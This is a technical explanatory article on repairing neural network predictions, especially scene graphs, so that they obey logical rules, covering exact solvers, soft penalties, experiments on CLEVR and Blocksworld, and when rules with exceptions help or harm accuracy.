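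Proving that an answer is the best often takes much longer than finding a good one. *CONSTRAINER* (2026) compares a neural network for scheduling and other optimisation problems with an exact solver. The solver was within 3.23% of the best score after 53 milliseconds, but it needed 6.1 seconds to prove which solution was best. A gap of that size can matter more for scene graphs, whose scores are log probabilities. If the best graph scores −20, a graph that scores 3.23% worse is about half as probable.

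*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids the search by fixing the variables one at a time in a set order. Each variable gets the most probable value that the rules and the earlier choices allow. A preparatory step derives extra rules from the original ones, so that no early choice can leave a later variable without a permitted value. The result is always consistent, but it depends on the order. For the green cylinder and the red cube, if the program first fixes the relations from the cylinder to the cube, it accepts "left" (0.6) and rejects "above" (0.4). The inverse rules then determine the relations from the cube to the cylinder. The graph found in the previous section is over nine times as probable as the resulting graph. Starting with the relations from the cube to the cylinder would have produced the more probable graph.

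Konathala and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a network predicts the path with the lowest total weight across a video game map. On maps of 30 × 30 squares, the network alone produced a valid path 6.4% of the time. Adding the new step to the trained network raised this to 100%, whereas three exact methods for building the rules into a network exceeded the time limit. Only 11.5% of all the predicted paths were optimal, up from 5.1% for the network alone. The preparatory step can also be slow, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables that the rules tie together.

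### Constraints with fast exact algorithms

Some constraints have a structure that makes an exact answer easy to find. *PlantPose* (Liu, Santo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the branching skeleton of a plant from a single image. Its network detects points along the branches and predicts the probability that an edge joins each pair. The edges should form a tree, meaning a single connected piece without loops. With 384 points, the most in any test, there are 73,536 possible edges and about 10⁹⁸⁷ possible trees.

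Despite that number, Kruskal's algorithm, which finds a minimum spanning tree (the tree that connects all the points with the lowest total edge weight), needs little more than a sorted list of edges. It goes through the edges from most to least probable and adds each one unless it would close a loop. Suppose the edges AB, BC and AC have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the most probable edge to a fourth point, D, has 0.2. Choosing every edge above 0.5 would produce a triangle and leave D unconnected. The algorithm adds AB and BC, skips AC, and connects D by the 0.2 edge.

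Liu, Santo and colleagues set the weight of each edge to the probability that it does not exist. If the edge probabilities are independent, the tree with the lowest total weight is the most probable one. This is because all trees on the same points have the same number of edges, and the algorithm uses only the order of the edges, which is the same whether it ranks them by their probability p or by log(p / (1 − p)).

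Every graph in the training data was a tree, but the network did not reliably produce trees. Without the algorithm, 36.2% of its outputs were trees on synthetic images, 35.9% on photographs of roots and none on photographs of grapevines. Applying the algorithm to the finished predictions raised all three figures to 100%. It also raised the F1 score for joints and branch tips from 0.708 to 0.867 on grapevines and from 0.719 to 0.799 on roots, although the edges on roots were slightly further from their true positions. Also using the algorithm during training increased the scores to 0.870 on grapevines and 0.833 on roots.

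The algorithm changes only the edges, so it cannot make up for points that the network missed. When a network trained on other kinds of plants processed the root images, only 94.1% of the outputs were trees even after this step. Liu, Santo and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, but they mention that another network they tried sometimes produced no graph.

Fast algorithms of this kind also tend to stop working when someone adds a rule. For example, finding the best tree becomes NP-hard if no point may have more than two edges. A general solver is slower on plain trees but can handle the new rule as a few more inequalities.

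### When no solution exists

A general set of rules may have no solution, unlike the problem of connecting a set of points with a tree, which always has at least one. The consistency guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove applies only if the optimisation problem has a solution.

Sometimes the rules contradict one another. If an expert adds the rule that every object must have something to its left, the usual rules for "left" (nothing is to the left of itself, and the three-object rule above) then exclude every scene, because any finite set of objects has a leftmost one. Developers can find such mistakes before the system processes any images, and the preparatory step of Konathala and colleagues reports contradictory rules at that point. For scene graphs, the grounded rules depend only on the number of objects, so a developer can also run an ordinary solver once for each number, without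 any probabilities. If the rules conflict, many solvers can list a small group of constraints that cannot all hold.

Even if the rules are sound, the candidate labels can also be impossible to combine. To save time, a system may keep only the few most probable labels for each item. Suppose it keeps "left" and "above" for both (A, B) and (B, A), and must choose one for each pair. Every combination breaks an inverse rule, although the full list of labels contains several solutions. Neau and colleagues avoid this by letting a pair have no relation in the second stage, so the solver always has at least one valid option. Roth and Yih's label "none" served the same purpose.

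Repair is more likely to fail when resources are tight. In *Optimizing Nursing Care Taxi Dispatch Leveraging Integer Linear Programming Solvers* (2026), a trained model drafts the taxis' routes and a second step inserts the passengers the model left out. With few vehicles, the draft often uses more than are available, so the second step has more passengers to place and is more likely to end without a valid plan. Such a failure does not prove that no valid plan exists, because the second step tries insertions one by one instead of searching all plans.

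When a rule is false for a particular scene, the solver usually still changes a label to satisfy it and reports success, as in the example of the large block on top of a small one.

### Abstain, relax or return the raw output

If the solver finds no solution, the system can abstain by returning no graph. Every graph it does return is still consistent. This works well if a person or a slower program can take over, but a moving car needs some description of the road.

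Another option is to make a rule soft. With a penalty of 3 for each breach, the rule that every object needs something to its left would lower every graph's score by at least 3 but would no longer prevent a solution. The guarantee then covers only the remaining hard rules, so someone has to decide in advance which rules may be broken. Setting the penalties from the start saves the time of a second attempt.

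The system can also return the unconstrained prediction, which is available immediately but isn't guaranteed to obey the rules. If the solver has proved that no graph satisfies the rules, this prediction must break at least one of them. If the solver ran out of time, the prediction may still be consistent, which a program can check quickly by testing each grounded rule. It makes sense to run this check before calling the solver, because an unconstrained prediction that obeys every rule is already the most probable consistent graph. If the system returns a prediction that fails the check, it should mark the graph as unrepaired, because other programs may otherwise assume that the graph obeys the rules.

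## What did the first experiments on consistent scene graphs find?

Chen and colleagues tested their method mainly on computer-drawn scenes and also ran a small study on real photographs. A program that draws a scene can record every object, attribute and relation in it, so the true scene graph is complete. Researchers can then measure scene accuracy, which requires the predicted graph to match the true one perfectly.

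### CLEVR and Blocksworld

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) presented a program that draws simple scenes for testing how well models answer questions about images. Each scene contains three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders at random positions on a flat surface. The objects come in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The possible relations between objects are left, right, behind and in front.

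The program computes these relations from the objects' positions. For example, one object is "behind" another if it lies further in the direction the camera points along the ground. The inverse rules therefore hold in every scene. The program also leaves small gaps between the objects' centres in the image, so there are few near-ties like the one between the two mugs.

Blocksworld is much older and comes from SHRDLU, a 1971 program that moved simulated blocks in response to typed commands. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (Asai, 2018) adapted the CLEVR program to stack objects in towers. By default, this version uses only cubes and cylinders, gives every block in a scene a different colour, and allows a large block to stand on a small one. Chen and colleagues' scenes also include spheres and repeated colours, and some of their rules would be pointless without these.

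They wrote ten physical and geometric rules for Blocksworld, including the inverse rules, the ban on placing anything on a sphere, and the rule that all objects in a tower lie on the same side of any object outside it. They then invented four more rules for each dataset.

In Blocksworld, one invented rule requires every large cube to have something on top of it, so no tower can have a large cube at the top. Another requires every yellow object to have something to its right, so the rightmost tower cannot contain anything yellow. In CLEVR, no metal object may be behind a rubber one, and every large cube must have a small cylinder behind it. These rules connect attributes with relations, so if the base model predicts a yellow block in the rightmost tower, the solver has to change either the block's colour or the positions.

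Random scenes often break the invented rules. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the programs repeatedly and kept only the scenes that satisfied every rule. Each dataset's test set had 2,000 such scenes.

### Two base models

The relation model learns relations from labelled examples, using the separate object, attribute and relation networks described earlier. The coordinate model learns to estimate each object's position, and ordinary code, rather than a relation network, compares the positions to work out the relations.

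The coordinate model follows a design by Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*. One network finds the objects, and another uses each object's part of the image and the whole image to estimate the object's position in three dimensions. With these networks trained on 4,000 images, their system answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly, so CLEVR was nearly solved four years before the experiments on consistency. CLEVR's creators had warned that "accuracy on CLEVR is not an end goal in itself", because a system designed around such a simple world may fail elsewhere.

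The coordinate model needs the exact position of every object in its training images. A drawing program can supply these positions automatically. People who label photographs can't easily measure positions, but they can label relations such as "left of", so the relation model is more realistic for most uses.

Chen and colleagues trained both models on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 images. They started from the same initial weights each time and set aside a tenth of the images to choose which version of each model to keep.

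### Results with 4,000 training images

The figures before and after repair were as follows.

| Dataset and base model | Strict relation recall | Scene accuracy | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, relation model | 98.41% → 99.65% | 82.50% → 98.85% | 90.90% → 100% |
| Blocksworld, coordinate model | 99.42% → 99.42% | 98.20% → 98.20% | 100% → 100% |
| CLEVR, relation model | 99.91% → 99.97% | 99.30% → 99.90% | 99.90% → 100% |
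| CLEVR, coordinate model | 99.49% → 99.58% | 99.00% → 99.20% | 99.85% → 100% |

On Blocksworld, the relation model alone got 350 of the 2,000 scenes wrong, and repair reduced this to 23. On CLEVR, where the model already made few errors, repair reduced the number of wrong scenes from 14 to 2.

Repair helped the relation model so much on Blocksworld because the model's predictions are highly redundant. Of the roughly 10¹⁰⁸ combinations of relations between ten objects, only 10! × 2⁹, or about 1.9 billion, describe objects standing in a row of towers, so a single wrong relation will usually conflict with many correct ones.

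If an object is beside a tower, for example, the solver has to place it on the same side of every block, so several confident predictions can outweigh a doubtful one. This works as long as the errors are mostly isolated, which they were not in the earlier example, where one blurred edge affected several predictions at once.

The coordinate model gained almost nothing because its relations already obey the geometric rules. Suppose the true horizontal positions of blocks A and B are 2.00 and 2.10, but the network estimates 2.12 and 2.05. The code places A to the right of B and B to the left of A. Both relations are false, but they are consistent with each other, so the solver has nothing to repair. The code also returns each relation as a certainty instead of a probability, which gives the solver no evidence for choosing a different one. Chen and colleagues note that repair could therefore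 improve only the attributes, using the invented rules. On Blocksworld, the coordinate model produced wrong graphs for 36 scenes, and all 36 graphs were consistent.

### A discrepancy in the figures

The relation model's gains are larger than its consistency rates should allow. On Blocksworld, 90.90% of its graphs were already consistent, and the solver leaves consistent graphs unchanged. Repair could therefore correct at most the other 9.10%, which would raise scene accuracy from 82.50% to no more than 91.60%, but the reported accuracy is 98.85%. The relation model's results show the same discrepancy on both datasets at every training size.

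Chen and colleagues do not explain this, and the published figures are not enough to determine the reason. Perhaps the consistency rates before repair cover only some of the rules, such as the four invented ones. In that case, the unrepaired graphs broke the full set of rules more often than the table suggests, and the gain in accuracy is real. Or the graphs they scored before repair may not have been the most probable unconstrained graphs, in which case part of the gain came from a better way of reading the network's output and not from the rules.

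### Results with less training data

Repair made an even larger difference when the relation model had fewer images to learn from. The scene accuracies on Blocksworld were as follows.

| Training images | Relation model alone | Relation model, repaired | Coordinate model, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.30% | 95.90% | 94.90% |
| 2,000 | 75.95% | 98.20% | 97.75% |
| 3,000 | 78.30% | 98.60% | 97.60% |
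| 4,000 | 82.50% | 98.85% | 98.20% |

Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 4,000 images raised the relation model's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Using the rules to repair the output of the model trained on 1,000 images raised accuracy by 21.6 points and reduced the number of wrong scenes from 514 to 82.

The repaired relation model also did slightly better than the coordinate model at every size. Chen and colleagues consider this one of their most important findings, because it suggests that rules can make up for the lack of exact positions in the training data. The lead is 0.45 to 1 percentage point, or 9 to 20 scenes, and could partly reflect chance differences in training. But the rules closed a large gap, since the relation model was at least 15 points behind without repair.

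On CLEVR, the relation model trained on 1,000 images improved from 97.05% to 98.80%. The coordinate model trained on the same number of images learned colours so badly that repair barely helped.

### Training only on scenes that obey the rules

A network trained only on scenes that obey the rules might learn the rules and need no solver. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained each base model once on 4,000 random scenes and once on 4,000 scenes that satisfied every rule. They measured scene accuracy without repair, on test scenes that also satisfied every rule.

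| Dataset and base model | Trained on random scenes | Trained on rule-abiding scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, relation model | 85.10% | 89.80% |
| Blocksworld, coordinate model | 98.85% | 98.75% |
| CLEVR, relation model | 99.50% | 98.05% |
| CLEVR, coordinate model | 99.10% | 98.05% |

Training on scenes that obeyed the rules helped the relation model on Blocksworld, made no real difference to the coordinate model there, and hurt both models on CLEVR. Chen and colleagues conclude that such training data may help a weak model but can harm one that is already accurate.

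The harm may come from a loss of variety, though they did not test this. A random CLEVR scene with a large cube passes the filter only if a small cylinder stands behind the cube, so large cubes are probably rarer in the filtered data. On a separate test set in which every scene contained a large cube, the relation model scored 98.30% after training on random scenes but only 93.90% after training on rule-abiding ones, which fits this explanation.

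Even on Blocksworld, the relation model's predictions did not follow the rules more often when it was trained on rule-abiding scenes instead of random ones. The consistency rate was 92.50% with rule-abiding scenes and 92.45% with random ones. On test scenes with a large cube, training on rule-abiding scenes raised scene accuracy from 78.65% to 85.40%, but the consistency rate fell from 94.85% to 92.85%.

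The gain on Blocksworld is also uncertain. After training on 4,000 rule-abiding scenes, the relation model scored 89.80% in this experiment but 82.50% in the repair experiment. This 7.3-point gap is larger than the 4.7 points gained from the rule-abiding scenes. Chen and colleagues kept the best of several training runs in this experiment, whereas the repair experiment used fixed initial weights and set aside a tenth of the images. Their statistical analysis compared scores across groups of 200 test scenes, so it shows how much the results vary between test scenes but not how much they would vary between training runs.

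### Rules that were true by construction

All the test scenes obeyed the rules, so the correct graph was always among those the solver could return. Chen and colleagues also rely on this condition to prove that repair never lowers scene accuracy.

Without the filter, scenes that break a hard rule would be common, and a repaired graph can never match such a scene. For example, if one in six towers has a large cube on top, 52% of scenes with four towers break the rule that large cubes must support something. With all the rules enforced, scene accuracy on these unfiltered four-tower scenes could not exceed 48%, even with a perfect base model.

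The physical rules do not have this weakness, because they hold in every Blocksworld scene, filtered or not. The coordinate model's results suggest that they also account for most of the relation model's improvement. The coordinate model satisfies these rules automatically, so its gains come only from the invented rules. With 4,000 training images, those gains were zero on Blocksworld and 0.2 points on CLEVR. The comparison is imperfect, because the invented rules could change only attributes in the coordinate model's output, but both attributes and relations in the relation model's. A direct test would be to repair the relation model's output with the physical rules alone, but Chen and colleagues report results only for all the rules together.

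The researchers acknowledge that their measurements do not show whether the method would work in self-driving cars. Exceptions are less predictable in real traffic than in filtered scenes, and experts may state a rule imprecisely. The experiments do show that a solver can correct many of a network's errors when the rules are true and connect most of its predictions.

### A later test with fewer rules

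Repair helps much less when the rules connect fewer predictions. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, used 1,200 Blocksworld images with three to eight objects each. They used GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, instead of training a network, and asked it yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether one object was on top of another. They converted the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a probability for each statement, and adjusted these using separate images with known answers.

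A planning program derived the rules from a formal description of the task. Under these rules, an object can rest on the table or on one block, but not both, and a block can support at most one object. Azran and Keren then found the most probable description of each image that obeyed the rules, which is the same as repair. This description was completely correct for 79% of the images, no better than the unconstrained prediction. In a smaller comparison on 135 images, 67.4% were completely correct with the rules and 66.7% without, a difference of one image.

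The type of rule probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier experiments. Each of these rules allows at most one of several statements to be true. A solver can use such a rule to remove a false statement, but the rule never requires it to add a missing one. If the base model fails to detect that a block rests on another, the description lacks a support for that block but still satisfies the rules. There were also no left and right relations, which gave the solver many predictions to compare in the earlier experiments. The same kind of rule helped somewhat more on images of groceries on tables, where the share of correct descriptions rose from 29% to 34%.

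Azran and Keren got a larger improvement by keeping several descriptions instead of one. They added rule-abiding descriptions, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reached 90%. For a typical Blocksworld image this took only one or two descriptions, and the set contained the correct one 93% of the time.

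## When does obeying the rules make predictions more accurate?

On Blocksworld, repair raised scene accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in one experiment and not at all in another. If the rules are true, repair cannot lower scene accuracy, however poor the base model is. The size of the gain and the effect on individual relations depend on the base model's probabilities. If the rules have exceptions, repair can replace correct predictions with wrong ones.

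### Why a correct graph survives repair

Chen and colleagues state as a theorem that scene accuracy after repair is at least as high as before. The argument for a single scene has four steps:

1. The unconstrained graph takes the most probable value of every item, so no other graph is more probable.
2. Suppose that this graph is correct, meaning that it matches the true scene completely.
3. The true scene obeys every rule, so the unconstrained graph obeys every rule too.
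4. The solver looks for the most probable graph that obeys the rules. The unconstrained graph is among the candidates and nothing beats it, so the solver returns it.

Repair therefore leaves every correct graph unchanged and corrects some of the wrong ones, so the number of correct graphs cannot fall. This holds even if the base model's probabilities are inaccurate.

Step 3 assumes that the true scene obeys every rule, but the printed theorem doesn't state this. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) proves the same result for any set of true/false labels. Its definition of a dataset includes the assumption by requiring every example's true labels to satisfy the rules.

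Step 4 does not account for ties between equally probable graphs. If the base model gives a block a probability of 0.5 for red and 0.5 for blue, the unconstrained graph may correctly colour the block red, while the solver returns an equally probable graph with a blue block. Checking whether the unconstrained graph already obeys the rules, and calling the solver only if it doesn't, prevents this. It also preserves correct graphs when the solver would run out of time.

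The theorem also assumes that the "before" graph is the one with the highest product of probabilities. Many systems instead keep the most probable relation for each ordered pair, even if its probability is below 0.5. Suppose the top relation from A to B is "above", with probability 0.4, and the top relation from B to A is "below", with probability 0.45. If both are true, this graph is correct and consistent. But, as with the cylinder and the cube, the solver keeps both relations only if their probabilities add up to more than 1. Here they add up to 0.85, so it removes both.

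### Single relations can get worse

The theorem's guarantee applies to whole graphs, not to the individual relations in them. Suppose that a is to the left of b, so the true relations are left(a, b) and right(b, a). The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and every other relation a probability close to zero. The unconstrained prediction then includes only left(a, b), one of the two true relations.

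Under the inverse rule, either both relations hold or neither does. The probability that both hold is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the probability that neither holds is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the solver removes left(a, b). Relation recall falls from one half to zero. Scene accuracy stays at zero, which the theorem allows.

The base model's one serious mistake was the score of 0.1 for right(b, a). Because the rule links the two relations, this bad score outweighed the better one. The solver's choice was sensible given the base model's probabilities, since "neither" has a probability of 0.36 ÷ 0.42, or about 86%, among the two permitted options.

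Even with accurate probabilities, the best whole graph may not have the fewest wrong values on average. Suppose that exactly one of three people is driving a car, and that their probabilities of being the driver, given this rule, are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The solver names the first person. This is right 40% of the time, but otherwise it produces two errors, a false driver and a missed one, for an average of 1.2 errors. Naming nobody always produces one error, which is fewer on average, but it breaks the rule and is never completely correct.

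Chen and colleagues saw no such losses in their experiments on Blocksworld and CLEVR. Repair improved 73% of the measurements they compared and left the rest unchanged, including those for relation recall. They point out that only scene accuracy has a formal guarantee.

### What a true rule does to the probabilities

A true rule always makes the true answer more probable. Let p be the probability that the base model gives to the true answer, which may be a whole scene graph, and let q be the total probability of all answers that obey the rule. Conditioning on the rule, as in the cylinder and cube example, excludes the answers that break it and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so the true answer's probability rises from p to p/q.

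The effect on two different predictions is as follows.

| True answer before (p) | All answers that obey the rule (q) | True answer after (p/q) | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

In the second row, the rule removes half of the total probability and doubles the probability of the true answer, a larger relative increase than in the first row. But the true answer is still very unlikely, because nearly all of the remaining probability belongs to wrong answers that obey the rule. Enforcing the rule more strictly cannot eliminate these answers, so improving the prediction further requires another rule or better probabilities.

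The solver returns the true answer if every other answer that obeys the rules is less probable. Repair therefore corrects a wrong graph when every graph that the base model preferred to the true one breaks a rule. This could happen even in the second row, if dozens of wrong answers obey the rule and each has a probability below 0.02. The solver would then be right even though p/q is only 0.04.

To report p/q, a program must add up the probabilities of all the permitted answers to get q. Ledaguenel and colleagues note that such counting problems are generally much harder than finding the best answer. A system may therefore be able to repair a large graph but not calculate how likely the result is to be correct.

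### How much true rules help in tests

Real datasets come with fixed rules, which makes it hard to see which rules help. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) presents a program that generates artificial tasks with however many rules the user wants. In one set of tasks, a network predicts a list of true/false values, and every correct list obeys a set of random clauses. If a prediction breaks a clause, a MaxSAT solver finds a list that obeys them all and changes as few values as possible. Unlike the solver of Chen and colleagues, this one does not use the network's confidence in each value.

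| Clauses per variable | Unrepaired predictions that broke a rule | Gain in accuracy from repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.46% | 3.86 points |
| 3 | 8.68% | 2.90 points |
| 4 | 4.04% | 1.60 points |

Accuracy here is the share of lists in which every value is right. Every prediction that broke a rule was wrong, so repair could have corrected all of them. Judging by the gains in accuracy, it probably corrected between a third and two fifths of them and made the rest consistent but still wrong. These fractions are approximate because the researchers chose the best network separately for each method.

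Repair helped most with an intermediate number of rules, at two clauses per variable. With few clauses, almost any list satisfies the rules, so there is little to repair. With many, only a few lists do, and the network learns them from the training examples. The gain also depended on the amount of training data. At two clauses per variable, it was 5.29 points with 80 training examples, 6.14 with 400 and 1.70 with 16,000.

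Consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In tasks where the network predicted numbers, adding clauses brought its unrepaired predictions closer to the correct values but further from satisfying the rules. Buleshnyi and colleagues added a correction layer that guaranteed consistent true/false values. At four clauses per variable, accuracy was 1.58 points lower with the layer than without it, a difference only slightly larger than the margin of error.

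Ledaguenel and colleagues tested exact repair on handwritten digits and on two collections of photographs with nested categories. One collection has 100 classes, such as "crocodile", in 20 groups, such as "reptile". Its rules state which group each class belongs to and which labels exclude one another, and a prediction counted as correct only if all 120 labels were right. Repair improved accuracy significantly in all three tasks. The gain shrank with larger networks but levelled off above zero.

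Other tests have found no gain in accuracy. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) reports that repair reduced the share of rule violations in a document classification task to zero, from 13.3% for one model and 8.5% for another, but accuracy stayed the same. The paper says this was expected because the repair was meant to improve logical coherence, not factual accuracy.

### When some true scenes break the rule

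The discussion so far has assumed that every true answer obeys the rules. Wang and colleagues also analyse rules with exceptions. They study classification, where each input has one true label, but a whole scene graph can be treated as a single label from a very long list.

Their theorem compares the model's violation rate, V(model), with the exception rate, V(truth). The violation rate is the average probability that the base model gives to rule-breaking answers, so a model that always gives them 5% has a violation rate of 5%, even if its top answers never break the rule. The exception rate is the share of inputs whose true answer breaks the rule.

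Their measure of error, or risk, is the average cross-entropy loss, −log p, with p as before. Constrained inference subtracts a penalty μ from the score of every rule-breaking answer. This divides the answer's probability by e^μ, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. An infinite penalty makes the rule hard. The theorem states that some penalty above zero lowers the risk if and only if

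V(model) > V(truth)

The reason is easiest to see with a very small penalty. Suppose the model gives a total probability of v to rule-breaking answers for a particular image. The penalty removes a little of this probability, and rescaling then raises the log probability of every answer by about μv. If the true answer obeys the rule, that is the whole effect. If the true answer breaks the rule, it also loses μ. Averaged over all images, the loss falls by about

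μ × (V(model) − V(truth))

Penalising violations of a rule makes predictions more accurate only if the model breaks the rule more often than the true labels do. If a small penalty doesn't help, a larger one won't either, because each increase lowers the model's violation rate and so makes the next increase less useful. The best penalty makes the model break the rule exactly as often as the true labels do.

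For example, suppose the model gives 10% of the probability to rule-breaking answers for every image, but only 1% of the true answers break the rule. The best penalty is then log 11, or about 2.4, which divides the probability of each rule-breaking answer by 11. For any penalty, Wang and colleagues prove that the risk falls by at least

V(model) × (1 − e^−μ) − μ × V(truth)

They use this to calculate how large the penalty can be without raising the risk. If the model breaks the rule twice as often as the true answers do, the limit is about 1.59. If it breaks the rule ten times as often, the limit is almost 10. An infinite penalty always raises the risk for a rule with exceptions, because it gives some true answers a probability of zero, which makes the cross-entropy loss infinite.

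For a rule without exceptions, an infinite penalty is best, and the risk falls by the average of −log q. This matches the earlier formula, since −log(p/q) is smaller than −log p by −log q. But a lower cross-entropy loss does not necessarily mean more correct answers. In the table of p and q, the loss falls by 0.29 in the first row and by 0.69 in the second, where the true answer still has a probability of only 0.04.

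Wang and colleagues therefore also consider a loss of 1 − p, which is the probability given to wrong answers. It falls by 0.20 in the first row and by 0.02 in the second. For rules without exceptions, they prove that the average reduction in this loss is at least the average of p × (1 − q). By this measure, rules help most when the model gives a lot of probability to rule-breaking answers but still gives a fair amount to the true answer. Their results for this loss are weaker because they show that a condition is sufficient for some penalty to help, but not that it is necessary.

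### Norms treated as facts

Norms are a common source of exceptions because people can break them. BRCommunity's *Verbalizing Business Rules (Part 16)* explains that people who write rules for business databases call norms deontic rules, and call rules that cannot be broken alethic rules. A record that gives an employee two dates of birth is wrong, but a record of someone smoking in an office despite a ban may be accurate.

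Chen and colleagues suggest driving rules such as turning counter-clockwise in a roundabout. They recognise that human drivers break such rules and say a system should then "gracefully degrade", but they leave these cases for later work.

Suppose a car is driving towards the camera in the camera's lane. The base model correctly predicts "oncoming" with probability 0.97 and "in our lane" with probability 0.95. A hard rule states that cars in our lane travel in our direction. The solver can satisfy it by changing the predicted direction, which divides the probability by 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32, or by changing the predicted lane, which divides it by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. It changes the lane because that reduces the probability less, so the repaired graph shows ordinary oncoming traffic instead of a wrong-way driver. The correct combination had a probability of 0.92 before repair. Conditioning on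 the false rule reduces that to zero and gives "oncoming, in the opposite lane" a probability of 0.62.

A system could report the high repair penalty (log 19, or 2.9) as a warning sign. The penalty does not prove that the rule is false, because a confidently wrong base model produces the same value.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 road scenes contain a wrong-way driver, and the base model gets 15 of these completely right. It also falsely predicts a wrong-way driver in 60 ordinary scenes. Enforcing the hard rule corrects all 60 but makes the 15 wrong, so the number of correct scenes rises by 45 even though every true warning is removed.

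A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how dangerous it can be to assume that people follow traffic rules. An Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road where there was no crosswalk. According to investigators' documents quoted in Fortune (2019), "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Streetsblog USA (2019) reports that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and so could not predict her path.

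The documents describe a gap in the design rather than a solver enforcing a rule, and this gap was only part of what went wrong. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

False rules also weaken other guarantees. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (2024) describes how to shrink the set by deleting every answer that breaks a rule. The guarantee stays the same as long as all true answers obey the rules. If 2% of true answers break a rule, deleting them could lower the guaranteed 90%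 to 88%.

### Soft constraints and what they cost

The usual remedy for false rules is to make doubtful rules soft. With the penalty of 2.4 from the earlier example, the solver divides the probability of the wrong-way driver by 11 instead of setting it to zero. The correct combination was 19 times as probable as the harmless one, so it is still the more probable of the two after the division, and the wrong-way driver stays in the graph. If the base model had given "in our lane" a probability of only 0.90, the ratio would have been 9, and the solver would have chosen the harmless combination.

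A soft rule does not guarantee consistency. Chen and colleagues object that when methods relax rules during training, any rule may still be broken with a small probability, which they consider too weak a guarantee for safety-critical uses. Another program that receives the graph then has to handle exceptions to the rule itself.

The same guarantee on scene accuracy holds for soft constraints. If the unconstrained graph is correct and the true scene obeys every rule, that graph has the highest probability and incurs no penalty, so it is still chosen. When the true scene breaks a rule, a hard constraint always rules out the correct graph, but a soft constraint keeps it if the evidence is strong enough.

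The best penalty depends on how common exceptions are. If only one true answer in 1,000 broke the rule instead of one in 100, the penalty with the lowest average loss would rise from log 11 to log 111. A wrong-way driver would then have to be more than 111 times as probable as the best harmless explanation to be predicted. The average loss gives a missed wrong-way driver the same weight as any other error, so a designer who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm should choose a smaller penalty.

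Data can help set the penalties. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) presents a network that predicts numbers subject to linear equations and learns how strictly each equation holds. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type, and it reduced violations of the equations but did not eliminate them. Learning a tolerance for wrong-way driving would be harder because most datasets contain few if any examples of it.

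A system can keep a weaker guarantee by giving exceptions their own label. The hard rule then requires every car in our lane either to travel in our direction or to have the label "wrong way", and using the label adds a penalty of 2.4. The solver makes the same trade-off as it would with a soft rule, but every graph it returns satisfies the new hard rule, and other programs can find wrong-way drivers by their label.

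## What happens when the base model is poor?

Repair does little to improve the accuracy of a base model whose probabilities contain little information about the truth. The clearest example is the CLEVR coordinate model that Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 images. It overfitted on colour, learning details of its training images that did not help it recognise colours in new ones. Repair raised its consistency rate from 65.40% to 100%, but scene accuracy rose only from 3.10% to 4.25%, and strict relation recall from 14.55% to 15.96%.

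Most of the model's other predictions were right. The lenient version of recall was 93.36% before repair, but a single wrong colour counts heavily in the two stricter measures. Training the same type of model on 2,000 images instead of 1,000 solved the problem, with scene accuracy reaching 97.80% without any repair.

The paper's conclusion reports improvements of up to 35 percentage points "along all performance metrics". Only consistency improved by that much, and only for this model and in the small study on real photographs. Scene accuracy rose by at most 22.25 points, for the Blocksworld relation model trained on 2,000 images, and strict relation recall rose by at most about 3 points.

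### The lost warning

For the 2,000 test scenes, the failed model's percentages correspond to the following numbers of graphs.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62 | 85 |
| Wrong, and breaks a rule | 692 | 0 |
| Wrong, but consistent | 1,246 | 1,915 |

All the test scenes obeyed the rules, so any graph that broke one was wrong. Before repair, checking the rules would have caught 692 wrong graphs, about a third of the total. The solver corrected 23 of these and made the other 669 consistent without making them correct. After repair, every graph passed the check, but more than 95% were wrong.

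Repair also removes information from anyone monitoring the system over many images. If the rules are true, the share of graphs that break a rule is a lower limit on the share that are wrong, and calculating it requires no labelled images. A violation rate of 35% would have revealed a serious fault. After repair, the rate is zero for every base model, so a system should record violations before it calls the solver.

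A low violation rate is weaker evidence of correctness. Of the 1,308 graphs that were consistent before repair, only 62 (4.7%) were correct. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a guarantee about formal rules covers what the user wants only if the symbols mean the same thing in the network's output as they do to the user. In the failed model's output, "red" did not reliably indicate that an object was red.

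### Rules that exclude too little

Two of the four rules that Chen and colleagues invented for CLEVR mention colour. One concerns scenes with a cyan metal object and a red sphere. The other requires neighbouring objects in the left-to-right order to differ in colour.

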